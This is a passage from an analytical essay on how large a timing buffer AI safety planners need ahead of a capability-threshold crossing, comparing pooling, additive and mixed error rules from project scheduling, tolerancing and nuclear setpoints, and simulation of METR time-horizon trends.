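*An investigation of buffer sizing techniques in critical chain scheduling* (Tukel, Rom and Eksioglu, 2006) used the same projects to compare ways of sizing feeding buffers. It compared the half rule, the root-square method and no buffer with two new methods, one that lengthens the buffer when people and machines have little spare capacity and one that lengthens it when tasks depend on many others. Both new methods produced smaller buffers than the half rule and the root-square method, and still gave sufficient protection against delay. Both also combine the variances of the tasks before adjusting for the features of the project, so this result is not evidence against pooling. *Analysis of resource buffer management in critical chain scheduling* (Tukel and Rom, 2006), a related paper on the same projects, took it as established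 that the half rule seriously overestimates buffers and that the root-square method does better, especially on larger projects.

The gain varies widely between projects. Shurrab and Abbasi (2016), in *Buffer Sizing Methods to Compare Critical Chain Project Management with Critical Path*, scheduled 120 randomly generated projects in three ways. Root-square buffers made projects 13% shorter on average than a traditional schedule did (standard deviation 21), while the half rule made them about 2% longer (standard deviation 25). With so much variation, root-square buffers probably lengthened a fair number of projects, and the shorter schedules are improvements only if the projects can keep to them.

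Slusarczyk and colleagues measured both how long the buffers were and how often they failed. They ran 2,000 simulations of a real project, with 16 tasks and a 22-week critical chain, to computerise local government offices around Wrocław, Poland.

| Method | Project buffer | Runs that overran the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Half rule | 13.2 weeks | 0% |
| Newbold's root-square method | 6.6 weeks | 0.2% |
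| A leaner root-square variant | 4.1 weeks | 6.45% |

Newbold's method halved the buffer with almost no loss of reliability. Slusarczyk and colleagues then set hypothetical penalties for long buffers and for overruns. Of the eight methods they tested, Newbold's had the lowest penalty when a week of overrun was penalized 80 times as heavily as a week of buffer, and the leaner variant had the lowest when the ratio was 20.

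However, these figures come from a modified schedule. Some feeding buffers were too long for the gaps available, so Slusarczyk and colleagues moved the surplus into the project buffer. Before that change, the project overran Newbold's buffer in almost 10% of runs. The ranking of methods also depends on the project. Tukel, Rom and Eksioglu's method for stretched resources produced small buffers on the Patterson projects but the longest buffer here, at 17 weeks.

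Other simulations suggest that root-square buffers are, if anything, too long. Tenera simulated 15 projects of 30, 60 or 120 tasks with three kinds of buffer, including versions of the half rule and the root-square method. With every method, at least 95% of each project's runs finished before the buffer ran out. In the projects with 30 and 60 tasks, the root-square feeding buffers were longer on average than the half-rule ones, probably because side chains tend to have few tasks. In *Buffer Sizing in Critical Chain Project Management with Network Decomposition* (2020), She, Chen and Hall compared six methods on 90 generated projects of 150 tasks each and wrote that earlier methods typically make buffers too long.

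Sources disagree about whether buffers are large enough. *Determining a Fuzzy Model of Time Buffer Size* (2024) starts from the problem that existing buffers do not guarantee even a 90% chance of finishing on time. One possible explanation for the disagreement is that simulations usually draw each task's duration separately and centre it on the estimate, which builds in the conditions that pooling needs. In *Buffer sizing for the critical chain project management method*, Geekie and Steyn (2008) ran experiments with and without bias in the estimates. Root-square buffers performed well without bias, but Geekie and Steyn judged them "unacceptably poor" with it.

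### From task delays to forecast errors

Task delays happen one after another, while the three forecast errors all shift a single date. This difference matters less than it might seem, because the derivation doesn't depend on the order of the errors. Errors in mechanical assemblies also all act on one gap at the same time.

In one respect, pooling suits a forecast of a single date better than it suits a project schedule. An early finish only helps a project if the next task can start early, and advocates of critical chain scheduling complain that traditional schedules pass on delays but not early finishes. In a forecast, if today's models are more capable than they look but computing power grows more slowly than expected, the two errors partly cancel automatically.

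The number of errors is a more serious difference. Pooling cuts the added total by 68% for ten equal margins, but by only 40% for the planner's three unequal ones. The central limit theorem also helps little with only three errors, one of which accounts for most of the variance, so the planner has to rely on the errors themselves being close to normal.

Schedulers also have far better records. A company that completes hundreds of tasks a year can compare its estimates with the results and learn how large its errors usually are. An AI forecaster can partly do this for evaluation noise, by retesting models on different tasks, and for input uncertainty, by checking old projections of computing power. But model error is fully visible only at the crossing, so the planner has almost no way to check in advance the margin that accounts for 60% of the variance in the example.

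AI planners might also be able to borrow scheduling's practice of monitoring how much of the buffer is left. Project managers prepare a response when it falls below a set level and act if it keeps falling. An AI planner could check the buffer after every new capability measurement. Taken at face value, the jump from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was five months of expected progress in half that time. It therefore used up two and a half months of the buffer, more than a quarter of the pooled 9 months.

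But unlike a project manager, who knows when a task has finished, the planner has only an estimate of a model's horizon. If Opus 4.6's horizon was at the bottom of METR's interval, it was no longer than the one measured for Opus 4.5, and the buffer would have grown by two and a half months. If it was at the top, Opus 4.6 would have used up 13 months, more than the entire pooled buffer.

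## The case for adding biases and pooling random errors

Pooling works only for errors centred on zero, because a bias doesn't cancel. Engineers in several fields therefore add the biases and pool only the random errors. If biases can make up a quarter of each of the planner's margins, this rule gives a buffer of 10.5 months, compared with 9 months from pooling everything and 15 from adding everything.

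### Mean shifts in tolerancing

The average size of a factory's parts rarely matches the nominal size exactly. Tools wear, and a manufacturer may deliberately make parts slightly too big because workers can trim an oversized part but must scrap an undersized one. Scholz calls the difference between the average and nominal sizes a mean shift.

The deviation of part i from its nominal size is then Δᵢ + εᵢ, where the mean shift Δᵢ is the same in every assembly and the random variation εᵢ differs between assemblies. The factory doesn't know Δᵢ exactly, but it can set a limit on it, as a fraction η (eta) of the tolerance Tᵢ. Almost all parts must still fall within the tolerance, so a shift of ηTᵢ leaves only (1 − η)Tᵢ for random variation.

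In the worst case, every shift is at its limit and they all push the assembly the same way, so they add up to ηΣTᵢ. The random variations still partly cancel, so they pool to (1 − η)√(ΣTᵢ²). The total is

T = ηΣTᵢ + (1 − η)√(ΣTᵢ²)

Scholz credits this combination to Mansoor (1963) and says that Greenwood and Chase (1987) developed it further. It reduces to pure pooling when η = 0 and to adding every tolerance in full when η = 1.

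With η = 0.25, the planner's buffer is 0.25 × 15 + 0.75 × 9 = 3.75 + 6.75 = 10.5 months. If all three biases are at their limits and bring the crossing forward, this buffer has the usual 5% chance of being too short, compared with 10% for the pooled 9-month buffer. If there is no bias and the random variation stays the same, the 10.5-month buffer has only a 0.5% chance of being too short.

The calculation assumes that the 4, 4 and 7 months already include room for bias. If they cover only random errors, the planner has to widen them first. Dividing each by 0.75 gives margins of 5.3, 5.3 and 9.3 months, and the same formula gives a buffer of 14 months. A margin taken from a published confidence interval may well need this widening. METR's intervals, for example, don't include noise in the task lengths.

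The buffer also depends on η. Scholz advises agreeing the limits on mean shifts with the people who run the manufacturing process, but AI forecasters have no comparable experience, and 0.25 is only an illustration. It may be too low for evaluation noise. ErnestScribbler's correction for people's failed attempts would bring the crossing forward by 1.5 to 2.4 months, or about 40 to 60% of the 4-month margin. The formula allows a different η for each source, and with 0.5 for evaluation noise and 0.25 for the other two, the buffer is 11.1 months.

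Some engineers cover mean shifts with an inflation factor instead. Bender's factor of 1.5 would make the planner's buffer 13.5 months. Greenwood and Chase called this approach a Band-Aid because it isn't specific to mean shifts.

### Why a small bias matters in a long list

When n sources have equal margins T and coefficients of 1, the mixed total is

nT × (η + (1 − η)/√n)

As n grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero but η stays the same. The total therefore ends up growing in proportion to n, as it does when the planner adds every margin in full. The table shows this for margins of one month each and η = 0.25.

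| Sources | Added | Pooled | Mixed | Share of the mixed total due to bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 months | 2 months | 2.5 months | 40% |
| 9 | 9 | 3 | 4.5 | 50% |
| 25 | 25 | 5 | 10 | 63% |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 32.5 | 77% |

Any η above zero eventually makes the biases outweigh the random errors, but with η = 0.01 this takes almost 10,000 sources. For a forecast with three sources, the size of the biases matters much more than how their total grows over many sources.

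The mixed rule also brings back some of the buffer inflation caused by splitting error sources. If the planner divides evaluation noise into two independent halves with margins of 2.8 months each, the buffer grows from 10.5 to 10.9 months.

Shifts with unrelated causes are unlikely to all point the same way, so adding them in full may be too cautious. Scholz therefore also proposed a version that pools the shifts with one another and adds the result to the pooled variation.

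### One-sided overruns in projects

Leach (2003), in *Schedule and cost buffer sizing*, defined bias as the "one-sided tendency of actual schedule or cost to overrun the model". Standard guidance was to size project buffers by estimating how much each task could vary, but Leach argued that buffers must also cover the one-sided overrun. Geekie and Steyn's experiments support this, because root-square buffers worked well only when the estimates had no bias.

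A schedule can be biased even when every estimate in it is fair. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), explains that where parallel paths meet, the next step has to wait for whichever path finishes last. If two independent paths each have a 50% chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is only 25%. With four such paths, the chance that all four finish on time is about 6%.

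A safeguard with several components can run late for this reason, and a similar effect can make the crossing come earlier. Suppose three developers each have a 50% chance of crossing the threshold by January 2030. If their progress is independent, the chance that at least one has crossed by then is 87.5%. A planner who needs protection by the first crossing but uses the central forecast for a typical developer will usually be late, even with perfect measurements. Developers share methods and hardware, so their progress is not independent and the bias is smaller than this example implies. But it is always towards an earlier crossing, so the planner should add it or, better, forecast the first crossing directly.

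### Trip setpoints in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers use a more detailed version of the mixed rule. A reactor has safety limits on quantities that matter for containing radioactivity. Instruments monitor these quantities and trigger protective action, such as shutting the reactor down, at a value called the trip setpoint. US regulations require a setpoint at which this action will correct the problem before the plant exceeds the safety limit.

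Instruments can be wrong, so the setpoint needs a margin. Babcock & Wilcox's *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report* (2012), written for a small reactor design, gives the rule for a rising quantity:

limiting trip setpoint = analytical limit − channel uncertainty

The analytical limit is the value by which the plant's safety analysis assumes protection has started. The channel uncertainty covers all the equipment from the sensor to the trip.

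The industry standard for this work is ISA's *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (ANSI/ISA-67.04.01, 2018). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) endorsed it in Regulatory Guide 1.105, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021). Under the standard, engineers pool independent random errors. They can add errors that are dependent, non-random or not normally distributed, or combine them in another statistically appropriate way. They must be 95% confident that the interval for each random error covers at least 95% of cases. If they have too little data for that, they use a bounding estimate and document their reasons for it.

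NuScale Power's *NuScale Instrument Setpoint Methodology* (2018) works through an example with eight errors, measured as percentages of the instrument's calibrated range.

| Error | Size | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C: random and independent | ±1 each | Pool |
| D and E: random, but each affects the other | ±1.5 and ±2 | Add together, then pool the sum of 3.5 with A, B and C |
| F: far from normal | ±2.5 | Add in both directions |
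| L: upward bias | +3 | Add to the upper side only |
| M: downward bias | −4 | Add to the lower side only |

The random errors pool to √(1² + 1² + 1² + 3.5²) = 3.9. The reading could therefore be too high by 3.9 + 2.5 + 3 = 9.4%, or too low by 3.9 + 2.5 + 4 = 10.4%. For a rising quantity, a reading that is too low is the dangerous case. Pooling every error that could make the reading too low would give only 5.6%, and adding them would give 13%.

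NuScale Power doesn't subtract the upward bias of 3 from the downward error. An AI planner who followed this practice would keep the full buffer even if a bias pointed to a later crossing.

Model error is the planner's largest error and the least likely to be normally distributed, so it could be treated like F. The planner would then pool the two 4-month margins to get 5.7 months and add the full 7 months for model error, for a buffer of 12.7 months. A planner who suspected that two of the errors shared a cause would add those two together before pooling.

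Pooling can also understate errors that build up over time. In *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), a draft of the guide, NRC staff considered an instrument that drifts by up to 1% in six months. They said engineers should allow 2% for a year, not the 1.4% that comes from pooling the two halves. A wrong doubling time works like drift. In the planner's example, it makes the forecast 7 months too late over 21 months, or one month per quarter. Pooling the seven quarterly errors as if they were independent would give only 2.6 months.

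### Setpoints and alert levels

An alert level is set below a capability threshold for roughly the same reasons that a trip setpoint is set below a safety limit. The measurement may be wrong, and the response takes time. The NRC draft told engineers to allow for delays such as the time a large gate valve needs to operate. For AI, the corresponding delay is the time needed to build the safeguard.

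This delay matters much more for AI. With a 12-month build and a 10.5-month buffer, the lead time is 22.5 months, or 5.2 doublings at 131 days each. The alert level would have to be a time horizon of roughly 4.5 hours, about 1/37 of the 167-hour threshold. Claude Opus 4.5, with a measured horizon of 5.3 hours, had already passed that level. Most of Google's "alert thresholds" may need similarly large gaps if their safeguards take a year to build, and smaller ones if the safeguards are nearly ready.

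Nuclear engineers can also check their error estimates by regularly testing each instrument and comparing its setpoint with the value they left at the previous calibration. If the change is larger than expected, the instrument may be faulty or the error analysis may be wrong. The NRC draft recommended overestimating errors when choosing a setpoint but underestimating them when checking for unexpected changes, because a generous tolerance could hide a fault. A forecaster could likewise plan with a long buffer but investigate even small departures from the forecast. But forecasters cannot calibrate their tests as engineers calibrate a pressure sensor, because no reference model has a known true horizon.

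The nuclear industry learned from experience to allow for instrument drift. According to NuScale Power, early plant specifications had no allowance for it, and operators sometimes set instruments too close to the limit to gain more room for normal operation. So many setpoints drifted past their limits that the instrument society began a review in 1975, and the regulator issued new guidance in 1976.

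### Random errors and biases in METR's estimates

In its March 2026 note, METR examined possible errors in its time horizons, especially the 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. The note lets us try the mixed rule on evaluation noise. The last column converts each effect into days, at 131 days per doubling.

| Source | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the crossing |
|---|---|---|
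| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | 131 days earlier or later |
| Choice of curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 81 days later |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower | 97 days later |
| Noise in task lengths | About 30% lower, with 0 to 60% possible | About 67 days later, with 0 to 173 possible |

The choice of tasks is the clearest random error, and METR's confidence interval already allows for it. METR considers the choice of tasks more important than the choices made in the analysis. The other three changes all lower the horizon.

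The choice of curve affects the horizon because METR's standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. When a model fails a few of them, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which raises the 50% horizon. METR showed this by changing Opus 4.6's results to perfect scores on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's results but lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9.

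Removing the public tasks lowers the horizon mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on RE-Bench, a set of five public AI research tasks. On one of them, its success rate was 100%, compared with 0% for Opus 4.5. A model could have seen public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thought the scores seemed legitimate. METR suspected that the 40% drop only showed how much a few tasks can affect the result. If so, the drop is part of the random error from the choice of tasks, and a planner who also added it as a bias would count it twice.

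Noise in the task lengths is a more convincing source of bias, since the longest tasks probably take less time than listed. To estimate its effect, METR added noise to the data, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This method is very uncertain, because adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. A simpler check, capping all task lengths at 8 hours, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15%, which would delay the crossing by 20 to 31 days.

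Together, the three downward changes would delay the crossing by up to 245 days, or about eight months. This is an upper bound because the changes overlap. METR also calculated combined results by applying the noise adjustment to private tasks only, with four different curves. These gave horizons between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, equivalent to a delay of 144 to 160 days. On the full set of tasks, the noise adjustment lowered the horizon by 36% with the standard curve, but by only 6% with a curve whose slope was the same for every AI model. Before the adjustment, that curve gave a lower horizon than the standard one.

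The combined horizons are close to the 320 minutes that METR originally measured for Opus 4.5. So if a planner accepts these changes, Opus 4.6 looks like hardly any advance instead of a large one, though a fair comparison would adjust both models.

The direction of a bias can also depend on how the planner defines the threshold, so an allowance that is safe to leave out for one threshold could be dangerous to leave out for another. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons but can double their 80% horizons. If the threshold requires 80% reliability, the choice of curve could move the crossing up to 131 days earlier. Noise in task lengths also makes 80% horizons look too short, by perhaps 20%.

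### Correcting a bias or buffering it

One objection to the mixed rule is that planners should correct a known bias rather than hold months in reserve for it. *Guidelines for Expressing the Uncertainty of Measurement Results Containing Uncorrected Bias* (Phillips, Eberhardt and Parry, 1997) strongly recommends correction wherever practical. Nuclear engineers also remove an error of known size and direction when they calibrate an instrument, and leave it out of the setpoint calculation. METR likewise corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had raised recent models' 50% horizons. The correction lowered some of those horizons by up to 20%, equivalent to a delay of 42 days.

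Often, though, forecasters know only a bias's likely direction or a limit on its size, as with METR's task-length noise. Phillips and colleagues faced a similar problem with measurements of parts in a factory where the temperature varied between 20 and 30 °C. Lengths are supposed to be measured at 20 °C, and the parts expand as they warm. Phillips and colleagues treated the expansion at the average temperature, 25 °C, as the bias and pooled the variation around it with the other random errors.

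A planner who starts from Opus 4.6 could do the same. The best estimate of the correction for task-length noise moves the central forecast 67 days, or 2.2 months, later. The true correction might be zero, so the planner also sets a margin of 2.2 months. Pooling this margin with the original 9-month buffer gives a buffer of 9.3 months. The latest start date moves almost two months later, because the forecast moves 2.2 months later and the buffer grows by only 0.3 months.

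If the planner can't correct a bias, pooling it with the random errors is a mistake. Phillips and colleagues considered a measurement with a bias twice its standard uncertainty. Pooling that bias into an interval meant to cover the true value 95% of the time reduced the coverage to less than 80%. In the planner's example, pooling the 3.75 months for bias with the 6.75 months for random errors would give a buffer of only 7.7 months. If all the biases were at their limits and pointed towards an earlier crossing, the miss probability would be 17%.

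Measurement experts and nuclear engineers disagree about whether biases in opposite directions should offset each other. ErnestScribbler's correction for failed attempts could bring the crossing forward by up to 2.4 months, while METR's correction for task-length noise would delay it by about 2.2 months. Phillips and colleagues would offset one against the other, leaving a net bias of 0.2 months and a buffer of 9.2 months. Under NuScale Power's approach, the favourable bias (the delay) does not reduce the buffer, which is 11.4 months.

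The net figure is better when both estimates are reliable. Here both are rough, so a planner who relied on the favourable one could start too late. A company that wanted to postpone an expensive safeguard would also have a reason to accept corrections that delay the crossing and question those that bring it forward. Ignoring favourable biases removes that incentive, but the buffer will sometimes be longer than necessary.

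When the direction of a bias is unknown, Babcock & Wilcox and NuScale Power both add it in the worst direction. This makes sense for an instrument that will repeat the same error at every reading, but it is harder to justify for a crossing that happens only once. If an error is as likely to delay the crossing as to bring it forward, and is independent of the others, the planner can treat it as random even if repeated measurements would never average it out. Someone still has to decide whether the two directions are equally likely. Under the NRC draft, engineers were expected to justify treating each error as a bias or as random, in enough detail for other analysts to reach the same result. METR's note provides some of this justification for evaluation noise, but evaluation noise accounts for only a fifth of the variance in the planner's example.

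## The case for simulating all the errors together

Adding, pooling and the mixed rule all begin with a separate margin for each source of error. A planner could instead use Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing every uncertain quantity at random, calculating the crossing date, repeating this thousands of times and seeing how early the earliest dates are. AI forecasters already use this method to estimate dates, but the planner would still have to turn those dates into a timing buffer.

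### How the simulation works

1. List the uncertain quantities, such as the best model's true time horizon, the doubling time and the future shape of the growth curve.
2. Choose a probability distribution for each, and specify which of them tend to move together.
3. Draw one value for every quantity and calculate the crossing date.
4. Do this 10,000 times.
5. Put the dates in order. The middle one is the central forecast, and the 500th has a 5% chance of an earlier crossing.
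6. Subtract the build time from that early date to get the latest start date. The buffer is the gap between the early date and the central forecast.

In the 4, 4 and 7 month example, each run would calculate

time to crossing = D × log2(H/h) / s

Evaluation noise changes the starting horizon h, model error changes the doubling time D, and input uncertainty changes s, the speed of progress relative to the forecast. The threshold H stays at 167 hours. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, with widths that match the three margins, the buffer is about 8 months, compared with 9 from pooling.

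The simulated buffer is shorter because a measurement error shifts the crossing by fewer months when progress is faster. When all three errors reach their margins together, the crossing comes about 12 months early, not 15. The formulas for adding and pooling leave out this interaction.

The simulation also shows that the errors are lopsided. The crossing has a 5% chance of coming more than 8 months early and a 5% chance of coming more than 13 months late. Pooling gives a 9-month buffer in both directions.

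Simulation can handle dependent errors without a new formula. If the errors in D and s always move together, the planner draws them as a pair, and the buffer grows to 10 months. Pooling can handle a constant correlation with an extra term, but it can't handle errors that move together only in extreme cases.

The planner can also simulate the build time instead of treating it as fixed. If a 12-month build has a 5% chance of taking 18 months or more, simulating it along with the crossing moves the latest start date about two months earlier.

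With 10,000 runs, chance variation in the simulation is small. If the distributions are right, the date the simulation gives for a 5% risk will nearly always have a true risk between 4.6% and 5.4%.

### METR's extrapolation to a one-month horizon

An early use of this method for time horizons shows how much the result depends on what the planner chooses to sample. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the paper that introduced time horizons, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) extrapolated their trend to a horizon of 167 hours, the threshold in the planner's example. METR released the preprint in March 2025. They chose 167 hours, or one month of work, partly because new employees start to generate value at around that point.

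They randomly altered the data 10,000 times for each of several sources of noise to see how much the extrapolated date changed.

| Source | What changed |
|---|---|
| Tasks | The sample of tasks |
| Runs | The sample of each model's attempts |
| Models | The sample of AI models used to fit the trend |
| Weighting and regularization | The settings of the analysis, in 10 combinations |
| Human times | Every task length, multiplied by a random factor based on the spread of real attempts |

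In the revised version of the paper, the central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. (The first version gave late 2028 to early 2031.) On the revised figures, a 12-month buffer would have had a 10% chance of being too short. If the errors were normally distributed, reducing that chance to 5% would have required a buffer of about 15 months.

The trend from 2024 and 2025 alone gave much earlier dates, with half the probability in late 2026 and 2027. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in that trend because it rested on only seven frontier models.

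So far the faster trend looks more accurate. The planner's 21-month forecast, which starts from Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, falls around September 2027, almost two years before the 2025 extrapolation's date of mid-2029. If the 21-month forecast is right, a 15-month buffer on the 2025 extrapolation would be about seven months too short.

More runs would not have helped, because none of the alterations allowed the trend to change in the future. Kwa and colleagues wrote that their plot left out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks represent real work, and that these two omissions were "responsible for the majority of our uncertainty".

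Both omissions now look larger than the one-year margin on either side of the central estimate. The trend did speed up. In the other direction, the gap Naam found between benchmark horizons and real research work was even wider at Google than at OpenAI. Google's factor of 41 would delay the crossing by 23 months if the threshold refers to real work.

The simulation did include noise in the human times, but METR reported that this noise had minimal effect on the results. When ErnestScribbler carried the same uncertainty through the whole analysis, the intervals around models' horizons widened by only 14%, because independent errors across many tasks mostly cancel. But METR also noted that most of the longer tasks have no human baseline. If its estimates for those tasks are all wrong in the same direction, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025, and drawing a separate random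 error for each task would not reveal this.

Newer measurements help only a little in checking the trend. By February 2026, even METR's enlarged set of tasks was nearly saturated, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The public plot of time horizons ended with Claude Mythos in May, at a horizon above 16 hours, where METR considers its measurements unreliable. Several later models, including GPT-5.5, had no published horizon.

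### Four curves through the same data

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tested how much the shape of the curve matters. Moss treated METR's tasks like exam questions, estimating each task's difficulty and each AI model's ability at the same time. Moss then let ability rise over time along one of four curves: an exponential with a constant doubling time, a quadratic or power-law curve that speeds up, or a saturating curve that levels off.

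All four fitted the data about equally well, but their forecasts were very different. Their scores for predicting left-out results differed by at most about six points, which Moss considered too little to choose between them.

| Curve | Average date of a one-month horizon | 95% interval | Average date of a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 |
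| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | Almost never | | Almost never |

These dates are not directly comparable with the planner's forecast, which starts from one model's measured horizon, but the gaps between them show how much the choice of curve matters. A planner who simulated only the exponential curve would see a 2.5% chance of a crossing before March 2028, yet the average dates for both accelerating curves are earlier than that. The quadratic curve reaches the one-month horizon 10 months earlier than the exponential curve, and the 125-year horizon 31 months earlier. Moss pointed out that the intervals are also too narrow, because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

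Moss also tried a curve on which the horizon becomes infinite at some date. The estimated date hardly moved from Moss's starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about the date.

A METR researcher replied that the quadratic and saturating curves would fit data going back to 2019 poorly, leaving the exponential and a slightly accelerating power law. Moss refitted all four curves to the longer record. The scores were even closer, at most about three points apart, though none of the smooth curves fit a 2024 bend in the trend well. Moss still preferred the newer data and doubted that the early models are much use for predicting the future.

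METR avoids fitting a curve that levels off because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate, but it does not show that there is no ceiling.

The conversion from human time to difficulty leaves similar room for error. Nguyen and Fithian found that their bent curve was more accurate than the usual straight line on all 12 of their measures when tested on tasks held out of the fitting, but the two methods gave nearly the same result for the strongest models. They thought the curve could flatten again for tasks longer than the current ones, though they did not dispute the exponential trend. If a flat stretch covered two of the planner's five remaining doublings, models could pass through it quickly, which would bring the crossing forward by up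 to 8.6 months.

### One parameter in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development speeds up sharply as AI takes over the research. Its AI Futures Model simulates this process in detail and has 33 parameters. One of them, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. This is the parameter that, according to METR, can move the arrival of an Automated Coder between 2028 and 2050. (An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers.)

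Simple arithmetic shows why the effect is so large. Suppose the next doubling takes D days and every later one takes g times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

D × (1 − gⁿ) / (1 − g)

This is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, which uses effective compute instead of calendar time. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5 with D = 131 days. It also includes the 125-year horizon that Moss treated as a possible threshold for the Automated Coder. At 2,000 working hours a year, that horizon is 15.5 doublings away.

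| Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a one-month horizon | Time to a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 26 months | 146 months |
| The same length | 21 | 67 |
| 10% shorter | 18 | 35 |
| 20% shorter | 14 | 21 |

If each doubling is 20% shorter than the last, the planner's crossing comes 7 months early, which is exactly the margin for model error. For the more distant threshold, the same change brings the crossing forward by almost four years. If g is below 1, even infinitely many doublings take a finite time. At g = 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 43 months.

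Partly in response to this sensitivity, a METR researcher built a much smaller model, with only 8 parameters, described in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The researcher acknowledged that a more complex model can be more accurate, but argued that it can also be more sensitive to its assumptions, easier to overfit and harder to understand. But removing a parameter does not remove the uncertainty about its value. For example, a model with a constant doubling time still assumes that g is 1.

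### Weighting the curves

Supporters of simulation reply that the simulation can include the competing curves. Each run first picks a curve at random, with probabilities that the planner chooses, and then draws the other quantities. Moss did this informally in one illustration, giving the quadratic and power-law curves equal weight, which gives an average date of December 2027 for the one-month horizon.

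The next table mixes Moss's exponential and quadratic curves in different proportions. It approximates each curve's early dates with a bell curve fitted to Moss's interval.

| Weight on the quadratic curve | Date with a 5% chance of an earlier crossing | Buffer before the central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | April 2028 | 5 months |
| 10% | November 2027 | 10 |
| 25% | August 2027 | 12 |
| 50% | June 2027 | 12 |
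| 100% | April 2027 | 7 |

The first 10% of weight on a fast curve moves the early date by five months, and the remaining 90% moves it by only seven more. At a 5% risk, a planner mainly needs to decide whether the fast curve should get appreciably more than 5% of the weight. A planner who thinks it should get at least a quarter doesn't need to settle on an exact figure, because the date changes little after that.

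The buffer is longest when the planner is unsure which curve is right. It shrinks again at 100% because the central forecast has also moved earlier. The early date is therefore a better guide than the buffer when two planners have different central forecasts.

Slow curves have much less effect. If the planner gives the saturating curve 20% of the weight and the exponential curve 80%, the central forecast moves more than a month later, but the early date moves only about ten days later. This makes the buffer between the two dates longer, even though the planner can start slightly later.

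But nobody can calculate the weights from the data, because curves that fit the past equally well keep roughly the weights they started with. As Moss put it, "Your priors rule here." The AI Futures forecasters combine methods based on time horizons, coding speed-ups and revenue, and each forecaster chooses their own weights.

Cotra made a similar judgement in setting a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised the figure because progress might have sped up. That median soon looked too low, but a formal simulation with the same weights would have looked too low just as quickly.

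A mixture also gives zero weight to any curve nobody thought to include. The planner could allow for this by adding a few runs with an arbitrary early crossing, but would again have to guess how early those crossings should come and how often.

### When the evidence falls outside the simulation

The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic was already a large surprise relative to the AI Futures Model. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on METR's assessment, the yearly rise in a composite test score had gone from about 15 points to about 29. METR's main estimate was a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Even for a past speed-up like this one, the estimated size depends heavily on the method. Other assumptions, including different ways of estimating how hard the questions were, gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. If time horizons sped up in the same proportion,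 a 21-month forecast would shorten by 2 months at the low end and 14 at the high end.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's findings implied a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, the group had run the model with each forecaster's own assumptions, and even the most aggressive version put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. One miss does not prove that the distributions were too narrow, since events with a 4% probability do happen. But a planner who had used that simulation to set a buffer at a 5% risk would have treated this pace of progress as too unlikely to prepare for.

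Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the simulation runs that matched the new evidence. This filtering updates every quantity together, including those nobody can observe directly. That is an advantage over a formula, which gives a planner with a pooled buffer of 9 months no rule for revising it after a surprise.

The result can still be fragile. If under 4% of runs have a speed-up of at least 1.7 times, filtering 10,000 runs for that speed-up would leave fewer than 400. Those runs also come from the edges of the distributions, which are mostly guesswork. Lifland and colleagues considered that the model itself might be wrong, in its parameters or its structure, but reached no strong conclusion about why. If the model lacks some cause of the speed-up, the remaining runs match the evidence for the wrong reason.

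Their methods also gave different dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which arrives when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Model filtered on the November speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extrapolation of AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of automation levels at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
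| Extrapolation of reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |

Filtering the remaining runs again, against an estimated speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, made the model's forecast later because that estimate implied slower growth in the speed-up than most of those runs had.

The forecasters now all expect this milestone in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. In August, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. He had also made a large revision earlier, when the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, only three months after the group published its model.

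These revisions concern other milestones, and they mix model error with new information about inputs. Still, after a revision of well over a year within one quarter, the planner's 7-month margin for model error looks low if it should hold 95% of the time. The planner can raise it without running a simulation. Using 10 months, the gap between Moss's exponential and quadratic curves, increases the pooled buffer from 9 to 11.5 months.

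## Whether the errors are independent

The pooled 9-month buffer assumes the three errors are independent. If they tend to move together, the planner needs a longer buffer, and how much longer depends on the correlation between each pair.

### Adding correlation to the formula

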